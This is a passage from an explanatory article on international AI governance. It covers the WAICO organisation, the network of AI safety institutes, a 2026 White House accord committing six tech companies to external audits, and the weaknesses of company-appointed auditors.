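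WAICO also lacks the United States, which has the most advanced developers. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members, yet both now need American licences for advanced chips. They have reason to stay on good terms with both the United States and China, and they gain little from an organisation that forces them to choose. If WAICO and Western countries wrote different standards, companies would face the duplication that common tests are supposed to remove.

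### Institutes and outside auditors

Western governments cooperate on tests through a looser network of AI safety institutes. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their first joint exercise, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model they could run without asking for private access. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and they now describe its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

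The network could draft common test methods for a standard-setting body, and its technical work fits the American preference for sharing good practice. But no treaty established it, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model. China is not a member, so it would have to compare tests with the United States through the two countries' separate dialogue.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee to oversee them and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it commits five of the most important developers to outside audits. Less than a week earlier, the US government had rejected a global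 regulator. The administration objects much more to international control than to audits as such.

How much these auditors discover will depend on who appoints them, what they may see and who reads their reports. If the companies choose and pay them, they will face the same problem as the societies that survey ships, which risk losing customers when they are strict. In shipping, port inspectors can board a ship and find what a surveyor missed. The European Commission can now do something similar for models sold in Europe. The White House accord gives American officials no such legal power over models that companies use at home.
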